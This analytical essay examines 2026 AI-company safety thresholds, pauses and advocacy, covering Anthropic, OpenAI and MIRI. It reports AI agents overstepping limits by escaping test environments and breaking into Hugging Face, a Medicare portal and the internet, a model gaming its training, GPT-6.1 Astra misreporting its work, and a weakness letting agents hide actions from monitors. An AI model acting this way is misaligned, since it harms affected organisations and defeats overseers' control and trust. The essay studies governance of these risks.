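Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap in place of the pause, with dated goals that it calls "ambitious, yet achievable". Anthropic does not have to stop anything if it misses a goal, although it says it will grade its progress publicly. The table draws on the current Roadmap (Anthropic, 2026, last updated 19 October) and on *Previous goals* (Anthropic, 2026), an archive of earlier goals.

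| Goal | Deadline | Position in late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Completed on 29 March |
| Choose and begin ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Completed by 2 April |
| Publish policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Completed by 8 July |
| Study how to do key work under extreme security | 15 May 2026, later 30 September | Postponed, then mostly completed |
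| Build a prototype that verifies which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Completed |
| Find jailbreaks better than outside testers do | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's constitution, the principles Anthropic wants the model to follow | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October, partly done |
| Investigate attacks automatically | 1 January 2027 | Open |
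| Record and monitor all critical AI development | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Make many security improvements across the company | 1 July 2027 | Open, with two areas added |

This is a fairly good record for eight months, though Anthropic chose the goals and judged its own results. Anthropic gives the most evidence for the jailbreak goal. Over several months, outsiders had competed for rewards by trying to get past three generations of its biological weapons filters on eight questions. An automated system then beat the best human attempt in 23 of the 24 combinations of filter and question and tied it in the other, taking a day or two each time. Anthropic also did not need the threat of a pause to make progress on at least one goal that it thought achievable, which it met almost three months early.

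The postponed goal shows that a deadline can keep a project going even when the company is free to move it. In May, Anthropic gave priority to ordinary security work and doubted that running its systems on isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. It could have dropped the study but set a new date for it. By October, it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, though it had done less on physical security than the goal described.

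The retired goal is more troubling. Anthropic had a good reason to stop one routine check of its training data, since the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. But it also admitted that it had tested its safety arguments on deliberately misaligned models less extensively than intended. The company had said it would try to avoid weakening goals simply because it couldn't carry them out, and retiring this one comes close to doing that. Anthropic still assesses its models' alignment, but the Roadmap now has no dated goal for improving its assessments.

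### Declaring a threshold when little depends on it

If Karnofsky is right that the old penalties discouraged honesty, Anthropic should find it easier to admit that it has crossed a threshold now that no pause follows, and it did admit this in November. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the change through successive versions of the prospectus for the company's share sale. In early November, Anthropic wrote that it might "imminently" meet the threshold for doubling the pace of AI progress. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

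Anthropic could make the determination because it counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one. Much of the available evidence is about the past, so waiting for proof could mean acting after the acceleration had happened. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's expectation, because it withheld its forecasts for future models and didn't name the models it had in mind.

The declaration supports Karnofsky's argument but doesn't prove it. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and companies that hide serious risks from investors can face lawsuits. METR had also published its findings five days earlier. Either could explain the declaration's timing. Under the old policy, though, a very similar test determined when Anthropic would have needed far stronger security, a pause or the escape clause.

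Under the new policy, reaching the threshold commits Anthropic to pursuing goals that were mostly on its Roadmap already. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications, and it was also considering changes to the policy to preserve human control over AI development, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. A threshold with few consequences is easy to declare, so it gives the public better information but does little to restrain the company.

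Anthropic can still restrain itself without a rule. It has delayed training its next model from November to January, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. But nobody outside the company could have counted on that delay beforehand.

Anthropic has kept changing its rules, revising version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy four times in under five months. The fourth revision, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July. Some revisions made the policy more precise. Version 3.1 explained that doubling the pace of progress means AI capabilities improving twice as fast, not researchers becoming twice as productive. It also stated that Anthropic can still pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate.

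### Designs in between

A group can choose something between an unbreakable promise and complete freedom to decide at the time. The mildest option is a trigger that forces a review by a fixed date. Anthropic used one for its data report, giving itself six weeks to publish a new goal or announce that it wouldn't. It met the deadline by announcing that it wouldn't. A forced review addresses the problem ARIA had, which was noticing a trend without realising that it called for a decision. It does nothing about bias, because the same people can look at the evidence and decide to carry on.

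A stronger design makes the planned response the default and requires a written reason to override it. Anthropic has promised that by 15 January 2027 it will either publish a policy proposal on the pace of AI development or explain why it decided against one. Letting critics read the reason should make a bad excuse harder to use, and the group can still override a bad rule.

The invented numbers from earlier can show when this design works best. Suppose that having to write down its reasons cuts the group's chance of wrongly refusing to respond from 25% to 10%, and that the group departs from an unsuitable rule 80% of the time. The table gives the average points lost.

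| Chance that the rule still fits | Bound | Free | Default with written reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.25 | 0.90 |
| 70% | 1.2 | 1.75 | 0.94 |
| 90% | 0.4 | 2.25 | 0.98 |

The default is the best of the three options when the rule has between about a 35% and a 76% chance of fitting. Above that, a group should bind itself. This result depends on the written reasons changing behaviour. If the group still talked itself out of the right response a quarter of the time, the default would be worse than a free hand whatever the rule's chance of fitting, because it would sometimes keep the group in a response that no longer made sense.

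Letting an outsider decide whether a company has crossed a threshold addresses the pressure Karnofsky described more directly than removing the penalty for crossing it. Anthropic has taken some steps towards this. Since April, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to be independent of shareholders, has been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and has had to approve the reviewers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that evaluators with access like an employee's have since started work there.

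METR reviewed the August report and thought the public version understated how much research had accelerated. But most of the relevant researchers at METR, like those at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. So an outside judge would have corrected Anthropic's description without necessarily changing its conclusion. Karnofsky also warns that suitable judges are scarce. Many of Anthropic's employees have friends in AI safety and may become important donors to the nonprofits that could review the company. So far, reviewers only give opinions, and Anthropic decides what to do.

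Promises can also depend on what others do. Anthropic has said it will make a significant effort to match a rival's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they work better and it can adopt them at a similar cost. Such promises reduce the fear of falling behind, but if two companies each promise to adopt a safeguard once the other has, both can keep their word forever without adopting it. They can avoid this if each adopts the safeguard now and promises to keep it unless the other refuses to follow. Either arrangement requires each company to know what the other is doing, and Karnofsky says that companies often don't know how well their rivals' safeguards work, or even how capable their rivals' unreleased models are.

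### What applies to a nonprofit

Anthropic's main justification for dropping the pause was competition, and a nonprofit has no comparable excuse. If the funder moves $4.4 million out of doctoral training when her trigger fires, no rival gains a dangerous lead. She might still reasonably move less if several other funders have already moved into emergency policy work, because that work would need her money less.

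She can also avoid impossible targets by choosing a response within her power. She won't get stuck in the grey zone as Anthropic did. The 100-hour reading may be ambiguous, as METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were, but she only has to satisfy herself and her board, not convince a government or her rivals that a catastrophe is near.

The pressure to misjudge the threshold exists here too, though much less money is at stake. Staff who run the doctoral programme would rather the threshold not be met, while people at a charity that raises money by warning about short timelines may be too quick to say that it has been. She can find an outside judge more easily than Anthropic can, because reading a public chart requires no access to confidential information.

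Time inconsistency is a problem here too, in a form that Anthropic didn't face. A student deciding whether to begin a six-year doctorate has to trust the funder not to withdraw in year three. News of faster progress will tempt the funder to withdraw, and students who foresee this won't apply. The funder therefore has reason to promise that she will support current students until they finish, whatever the news, and that she will use the trigger only to decide whether to accept new ones. The older grants will then keep some of her money in the slower programme for years after she has stopped believing in it.

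## What made AI companies pause or restrict models in 2026?

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, but by December both Anthropic and OpenAI had halted or postponed training more than once. OpenAI restricted one model because it had reached a danger level the company had already defined. Other halts followed incidents in which AI agents entered computer systems without permission. Outside groups that plan around these companies need to know whether thresholds or incidents matter more, because only thresholds can be known in advance.

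### What OpenAI's framework required

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 to set out what it would do when its models gained dangerous abilities. The framework now has two levels, High and Critical, for each kind of danger it covers, including cyberattacks. OpenAI may release a model rated High only with safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. For a model rated Critical, it must also have safeguards during development, because such a model could do serious damage before release.

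In cybersecurity, a model rated High removes a bottleneck that limits attackers, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach Critical. It can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

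On 5 February, OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time, rating its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex that way as a precaution. It also began a pilot scheme to give trusted users access for security work, according to Blockchain News' *OpenAI Achieves High Cybersecurity Rating and Launches $10 Million API Credit Initiative* (2026). OpenAI announced no delay to the model's release.

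The next level, Critical, did cause delays. After a few days of testing, OpenAI concluded on August 6 that it could not rule out a Critical rating for the unreleased GPT-6 Astra. The next day it published this finding and said it was pausing any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading company slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

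ARIA took about ten months to recognise what a run of surprising models meant for its award, while OpenAI took about a day, partly because it had already written down what such a result would mean. OpenAI also acted without waiting for proof, in line with Karnofsky's buffer.

OpenAI had to pause because its controls weren't ready. Six months had passed since the first High rating, and OpenAI knew from its own framework that a Critical model would need safeguards during development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on 18 August that a significant number of workloads were still on hold until engineers could move them to more secure systems. If OpenAI had also treated the first High rating as a trigger to start building these systems, much of the work might have continued.

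OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. The evidence in its *Path to Astra* (2026) includes expert-led tests in which Astra built complete attacks on a well-defended browser and operating system. Astra also scored 100% on a benchmark of known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it wrote a second test using 20 flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on that test than GPT-5.6 Sol.

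Two days after confirming the rating, OpenAI began releasing Astra. At first only a small group of testers could use its advanced cyber abilities, and OpenAI planned to give more defenders access later. The default version refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had further filters for requests the model didn't refuse.

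OpenAI itself judged these safeguards sufficient, and Astra had stayed within its authorised scope in the company's own tests. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The two sets of tests used different scenarios, so both results can be right, but a good score in one scenario doesn't guarantee good behaviour in another.

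### Incidents outside the framework

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack took place on 11–13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report. By 20 July, OpenAI had worked out that its own agents were probably responsible.

OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) on the latest models it intended to release. It delayed its largest planned run until 28 August.

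On 18 August, OpenAI attributed its two-week pause to both the Hugging Face breach and the early evidence about Astra's cyber abilities, but on 1 September it described the pause as a response to the breach. OpenAI hasn't published a start date. If the pause began around 20 July, it ended before the company reached its conclusion about Astra on 6 August. The breach is therefore the more likely cause of the pause, while the Critical rating may have helped prolong the hold on the largest run.

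The Preparedness Framework had not required OpenAI to prevent a breach like this one. The breach happened in an internal test, and a High rating required safeguards only before release. OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical. It had focused its monitoring on its coding agents and largest training runs, and did not monitor every model that used tools. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which describes how it meets Californian and European law, mostly concerns released models and covers internal use only in some cases. In August OpenAI accepted that it needed rules beyond the Preparedness Framework.

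OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. On 30 July Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, because someone had mistakenly left a contractor's test environment connected to the internet. Two of the affected organisations hadn't noticed until Anthropic contacted them, and it was still trying to reach the third. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had also taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests.

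In response, Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models for "several weeks", according to Reuters, and briefly stopped its own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that it also paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks, and that some of these were still on hold on 31 August. No capability threshold had prompted these pauses. Anthropic later admitted that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

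In another OpenAI incident, on 20 September, an agent in a training run got around the restrictions on internet access and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that a monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes but that the training run continued for about two and a half hours. In August OpenAI had said that, for its most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they couldn't confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. If this was one of those alerts, staff missed the deadline by well over an hour.

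OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and using them with tools. On 23 October it announced that it had resumed work on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. Before restarting, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, some escaped and reached the internet, so OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and improved its monitoring and its ability to shut models down. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI now trains these models without internet access.

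This was a stricter condition for restarting than the one OpenAI used in the summer. The company restarted its largest run on 28 August, after judging that the new safety and security requirements were in place, and an agent reached the internet 23 days later. But OpenAI again decided for itself when the defences were good enough. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which doesn't rule out routes that are harder to exploit.

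Two outside reviewers, METR and the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had also found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

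OpenAI was much slower to deal with an incident in Australia. In June, one of its experimental models gained access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The company found out in August and told the Australian government in September. It announced no separate pause for it, though by August it was already tightening its controls because of the Hugging Face incident. The delay in noticing is more worrying than the lack of a pause, because a trigger based on incidents works only if someone detects them.

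### Decisions that no threshold or breach explains

On 28 September, OpenAI said it had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety staff had found that the model sometimes went beyond what a user authorised and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model had become less likely to give up on hard tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

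It's unclear whether a written rule required the cancellation. OpenAI's standards for Critical models include protection against the model's own unauthorised actions, so the framework may have applied if GPT-6.1 Astra was as capable in cybersecurity as its predecessor. But OpenAI had not published a pass mark for honesty or for staying within a task, so nobody outside the company could have predicted the result from the framework.

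OpenAI had other reasons to be careful. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* notes that a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents. Florida's attorney general had also asked a court to stop OpenAI from releasing new models without outside safety checks. And a model that misreports its work is a worse product, whatever its effect on safety. Still, OpenAI gave up a launch on the day Anthropic released a competing model. The company planned to train the underlying model further and use it in later versions of GPT-6.

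Anthropic had made quieter changes before the summer. In February it noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was learning to game its training, for example by writing notes to an imaginary reviewer. It discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier copy of the model. In April it froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month, because its staff were producing them faster than they could check them. They found faults in more than 10% of the environments then in use. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and set conditions that each team had to meet before returning to its previous work.

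In the last delay of the year, Anthropic postponed training its next model until January. Chief executive Dario Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training to Strengthen Safety Measures* (Qatar Day, 2026) reports that the delay could last beyond January if the safeguards don't improve enough. Anthropic hasn't said how much improvement would be enough.

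Anthropic had declared in November that it had met its threshold for doubling the pace of AI progress, but it didn't give this as the reason for the delay, and its policy didn't require a delay.

### Thresholds and incidents compared

The table counts a rule only if the company had published it before the event.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Stated reason for acting | Response | Delay | Did a written rule require it? |
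|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | OpenAI treats GPT-5.3-Codex as High | Precaution against cyberattacks | Release with safeguards | None announced | Yes |
| February | Claude Mythos Preview games its training | To stop the model learning bad habits | Anthropic returns to an earlier copy | Three days of training lost | No |
| April | Anthropic can't check training environments fast enough | To find and repair faults | Freeze on changes to the environments | About a month | No |
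| July | OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | To secure research systems | Pause in some training, with the largest run on hold | Two weeks, and until 28 August for the largest run | No |
| July and August | Anthropic and the UK institute report unauthorised access by Claude models | To improve containment and monitoring | Halt to outside cyber tests and riskier training | Several weeks | No |
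| 7 August | OpenAI can't rule out that Astra is Critical | Astra's test results | Pause in Astra work that lacks new controls | Varied, with some work still on hold on 18 August | Yes: safeguards during development |
| 1 September | OpenAI confirms that Astra is Critical | Further tests | Limited access to cyber abilities | Several weeks for parts of development and release | Yes: safeguards before release |
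| 20 September | An OpenAI agent reaches the internet during training | To strengthen containment | Pause in training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | 11 days | No |
| 28 September | GPT-6.1 Astra falls short in alignment tests | Unauthorised actions and inaccurate reports | Cancelled release | Indefinite | Unclear |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces a later start for its next model | A higher standard of safety | Postponed training | At least six weeks | No |

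In three of the ten cases, OpenAI was following a written threshold. The rule always called for safeguards rather than a pause, and OpenAI paused only where the safeguards weren't ready. Another three cases followed incidents and led to broader halts in training or testing. The remaining four resulted from the companies' own checks and judgement, and include the longest postponement with a stated length and the only cancelled release.

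The Critical rating still had a lasting effect. OpenAI applies its strictest security controls to work involving Astra or other cyber models, and it monitors every use of Astra with tools. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. A two-week pause is about 4% of a year, so the permanent controls may cost more than the pause.

It's hard to tell how much OpenAI would have done about Astra because of the threshold alone. The company reached its conclusion about Astra less than three weeks after tracing the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, when it already had strong reasons to tighten security. February's High rating followed no such incident and caused no announced delay, but that is weak evidence about the threshold's effect because the framework didn't require controls on development at that level.

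Incidents don't reliably cause pauses either. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, but it had announced only two general pauses in training.

Even the longer delays were short compared with the time a safety group needs to respond. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it grows by about 6% in 11 days and 27% in six weeks. A pause at one company doesn't stop its rivals, so the industry as a whole would slow by less than those figures suggest. The funder, whose policy work takes a year, should not count on such pauses for the time she needs.

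Ten cases at two companies are too few to support a general rule, and several of them are connected. The companies also decide what to disclose and how to explain it. Anthropic didn't report February's lost training until the end of August. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic revealed that it had paused some of its training for several weeks. Most of that training had already resumed, so the pause was probably under way when Axios published the claim.

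At the end of November, OpenAI said that its pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it hadn't known whether rivals were taking similar precautions. It had a reason to stress the disadvantage, because it was using the pause to argue for common standards. It proposed that companies should have to show that their safeguards are good enough before their models pass an agreed capability limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI would base the limits on perplexity along with other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture the gains that models make by reasoning step by step.

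For the first limit, OpenAI mainly wants companies to show that they can still monitor their models. That evidence would have been more relevant to the incidents of 2026 than a rating of cyber ability alone, since OpenAI took months to notice the access to Medicare and had no model rated Critical when its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI has left open who would enforce the limits.

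## Do groups respond to capabilities or to public attention?

A group that wants governments to act needs evidence from benchmarks about what AI can do, and evidence from polls, hearings and bills about whether voters and officials are ready to respond. That readiness can change sharply when AI has barely improved, or stay the same while AI improves quickly.

### How problems reach the political agenda

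The political scientist John Kingdon conducted 247 interviews with people in and around the US government over four years for *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He found that an issue is most likely to get serious consideration when officials see it as a problem, someone has a workable proposal, and the political mood is favourable, all at the same time. Kingdon called this a policy window. Windows tend to close quickly, and the proposals that succeed have usually circulated among specialists for years.

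Anthony Downs's *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) describes a cycle in public attention to social problems. Experts worry about a problem before the public notices it. Then some event alarms people and makes them enthusiastic about solving the problem. They gradually learn how much a solution would cost, grow bored or discouraged, and turn to something else. Interest then stays low, with occasional revivals, but programmes and agencies created while enthusiasm was high often survive. Downs was generalising from examples. He expected the cycle mainly where most people aren't suffering from the problem and powerful groups benefit from its causes, and both conditions fit AI risk fairly well.

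A focusing event, in political science, is a sudden, harmful event that draws attention to a problem. In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland compared how the US Congress responded to several kinds. After earthquakes, Congress discussed how to prevent damage, because scientists and engineers were already pressing for prevention. No comparable group did so for hurricanes, and Congress talked mostly about relief.

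All three accounts suggest that a group should prepare before attention arrives. For example, if attention halved every three months after an event (an invented rate), a group that could respond in one month would still have 79% of the original attention to work with, while a group that needed a year would have 6%.

### MIRI before 2023

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has changed its strategy several times and published its reasons. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Yudkowsky soon concluded that such AI would not automatically be moral, and MIRI turned to the problem of aligning it with human values.

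One later change was explicitly a response to shorter timelines. In MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy*, senior staff reported that they now considered AGI before 2035 moderately more likely. They cited growing investment, companies that openly aimed at AGI, and AlphaGo, a Go program that had gone from losing to the weakest professionals to dominating the best within months. MIRI put more effort into research that might produce results sooner and into relationships with existing AI companies, since new companies would have less time to become influential. Nate Soares, its executive director, delegated much of his broad communications work so that he could do more research.

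MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) promoted an essay in which Yudkowsky argued that there would be no "fire alarm" for AGI. He cited an experiment in which smoke filled a waiting room. Three quarters of people who were alone reported it, but only a tenth did when they sat with two actors who ignored it. A fire alarm makes it socially acceptable to react, and Yudkowsky expected no event to do that for AGI before it was too late for a reaction to help much.

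Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the research MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed" by the end of 2020. He didn't know whether the idea, its execution or the difficulty of the problem was to blame. MIRI's staff thought they were working too slowly to meet a deadline they already believed in, and MIRI cited no new evidence that AGI was closer. The staff spent the next two years looking for a better plan.

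### The turn to public advocacy

In 2023 MIRI put policy and communications ahead of research. Malo Bourgon, its new chief executive, explained in the 2024 strategy update that MIRI had become less hopeful that anyone would solve alignment in time and more hopeful about persuading governments to halt development. The public had reacted better than staff expected to a podcast interview with Yudkowsky and his March 2023 article in *TIME*, which was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Leading AI scientists and company heads had also signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

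| Year | Evidence MIRI gave | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | AI progress, investment and companies' stated aims | Chose research that might pay off sooner, and worked more closely with AI companies |
| 2020 | Slow progress on its own research | Stopped concentrating on that research and looked for another plan |
| 2023 | Slow progress across the field, stronger AI models, and a receptive public | Put policy and communications first |

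Capabilities did contribute to MIRI's change of strategy in 2023. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some staff more than they had expected, and a poll of most of MIRI's researchers that autumn gave a median of nine years until AGI. But MIRI already had short timelines, and in 2017 it had responded to shorter timelines by moving away from broad communications. Its loss of confidence in research doesn't explain the timing either, since it had made that public by December 2020. Public attention was new in 2023. It grew in the same few months that GPT-4 arrived, so the effects of the two can't be separated completely, but attention probably explains the timing better than any forecast does.

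ChatGPT therefore made extinction an acceptable subject in places where it hadn't been, which was part of what Yudkowsky had said no event would do. At a Senate forum that November, the majority leader opened by asking each guest for the probability of a doomsday scenario. But people still disagreed widely about the danger, so ChatGPT was a much weaker alarm than the one in Yudkowsky's essay.

Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, dissented in a footnote to the update. She thought research was MIRI's greater strength beyond the short term, and wanted MIRI to support regulation with technical work, such as safety standards. She also expected more from influencing decision makers at AI companies than from regulation over the following one to three years. Bourgon's submission to the Senate forum gives some support to her argument about strengths. *Written statement* (Bourgon, 2023) introduced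 MIRI to the senators as a research nonprofit that studied technical challenges, so its research record was part of the reason to listen to it.

Most commenters on the update welcomed the change, but one predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would put people off technical research.

### What the new strategy achieved

MIRI needed a long time to build its campaign. Yudkowsky and Soares published their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in September 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT came out. According to MIRI (2026), its communications team took until March 2026 to grow from five people to 13. In the two and a half years between GPT-4 and the book, the time horizon of the best public models rose from about four minutes to over two hours.

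The book reached seventh place on the *New York Times* nonfiction list, and interviews with the authors drew millions of views. Several members of Congress told MIRI that the book had influenced their thinking. Yudkowsky and Soares helped brief Senator Bernie Sanders. Representative Brad Sherman held up the book at a hearing in January 2026 and later cited it when announcing a bill. MIRI's governance researchers also drafted a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes halting dangerous advances while people keep access to today's safe applications.

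Public attention widened MIRI's support, but its finances still depended on a few large donors. Its first fundraiser in six years fell short of its $6 million goal, bringing in $3.4 million, including $1.6 million in matching funds. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that 195 of about 350 donors were new, but that they gave only 38% of the money raised before matching. The philanthropist Dustin Moskovitz then gave $10 million, and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million.

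These results fall far short of the goal in MIRI's 2024 communications strategy, which was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. No major power has done so. In April 2026, Sanders said on a livestream hosted by his office that the Senate had held "no serious discussion about this existential threat" (MIRI, *Announcing: AI StopWatch*, 2026).

MIRI's fallback, however, was to build the legal and technical means to stop AI development later, and that idea has won much more support. In June 2026, Anthropic endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and in July over a thousand employees of AI companies did too. MIRI had argued for such an option for years, but the companies had their own reasons, including break-ins by their own models, so how much of this support is due to MIRI is unknown.

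MIRI has also done little to find out whether its communications work. In its fundraising appeal, it conceded that it was too early to assess the book's impact with confidence (MIRI, 2025). The appeal also says MIRI still needed to hire someone to measure which communications work, about two years after communications became a priority. A reader of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* on the Effective Altruism Forum asked for a concrete list of outputs and budgets for past years, which is a fair request of a group seeking public donations.

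The critic who opposed the move was therefore partly right about influence. There is less evidence that MIRI discouraged people from doing technical research, since most safety teams still existed in April 2026, though it may have discouraged some individuals.

### Three appeals to slow down

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter called for all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but none of the leading developers did.

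AI company employees published a later appeal, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July 2026. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 a few days later. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to create the technical and governance tools for slowing down AI development, because they believed that competition prevents any company from slowing down alone. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

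*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) links the letter to alarm over the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier. But the letter is about a capability, AI that automates AI development, which Anthropic had already warned about on 4 June. The break-in may have given people a reason to sign a proposal whose main argument was already available, which would fit the pattern Kingdon described.

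OpenAI also endorsed the letter. It said, in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that AI development might "at some point in the future" accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. OpenAI did not say how to measure acceleration or how much of it would require pacing, so outsiders cannot tell when OpenAI would think that point had come.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei wrote that AI was starting to improve itself across the industry. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing and promised to match that commitment.

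| Appeal | Recent capability news | Recent public event | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 22 March 2023 | GPT-4, 8 days before | ChatGPT's release, 16 weeks before | A pause of at least six months |
| "Pacing the Frontier", 28 July 2026 | Anthropic's warning about self-improving AI, 54 days before | OpenAI's disclosure of the break-in, 7 days before | Tools for a later slowdown |
| Amodei's essay, 12 September 2026 | First release of GPT-6 Astra, 9 days before | An Anthropic researcher's resignation, within the previous week or so | Evaluators, then coordination |

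### What the dates can show

In June, before the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic called for the option to pause, so the break-in can't explain that call. Safety groups' interest in advocacy also predates this summer's incidents. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* cites a February 2026 survey of leaders in the field in which advocacy, policy and governance were already the top priority.

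It is much harder to show that an event caused an appeal that followed it. If newsworthy AI events came at random, once every two weeks on average, a letter published on any given day would have a 39% chance of following one within a week. At one event a week, the chance would be 63%. Events were more frequent than that this September. OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating and began releasing the model in the first three days of the month, so almost any essay published then would have seemed like a response to an event.

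People's own explanations help a little. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the break-in was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it forced OpenAI to pause some training. This is direct testimony about one decision, but Altman has an interest in seeming responsible. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the nonprofit Evitable, guessed that many signatories had a general unease with many sources. If he is right, no single event explains the letter.

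The most informative cases are those in which public attention and capabilities diverge. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone. His resignation demonstrated no new capability, and other researchers had left AI companies over safety before. Yet according to Interconnects' *One resignation turned the embers*, discussion of extinction spread further than even experienced commentators would have predicted, more because of the environment in which he resigned than because of the resignation itself. A group could hardly have specified this event in advance as a trigger for changing its strategy.

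### Concern, salience and how long they last

The Pew Research Center regularly asks American adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited.

| Survey | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% |
| December 2022 | 38% |
| August 2023 | 52% |
| August 2024 | 51% |
| June 2025 | 50% |

The share of concerned Americans rose by 14 points in the eight months after ChatGPT's first weeks, then stayed almost level from August 2023 to June 2025, rather than fading as Downs's account might suggest. It also didn't grow with capabilities. GPT-4 was still the leading model in August 2023, and by December 2024 o1 had about ten times its time horizon. This poll would therefore have been a poor way to track AI progress over those two years.

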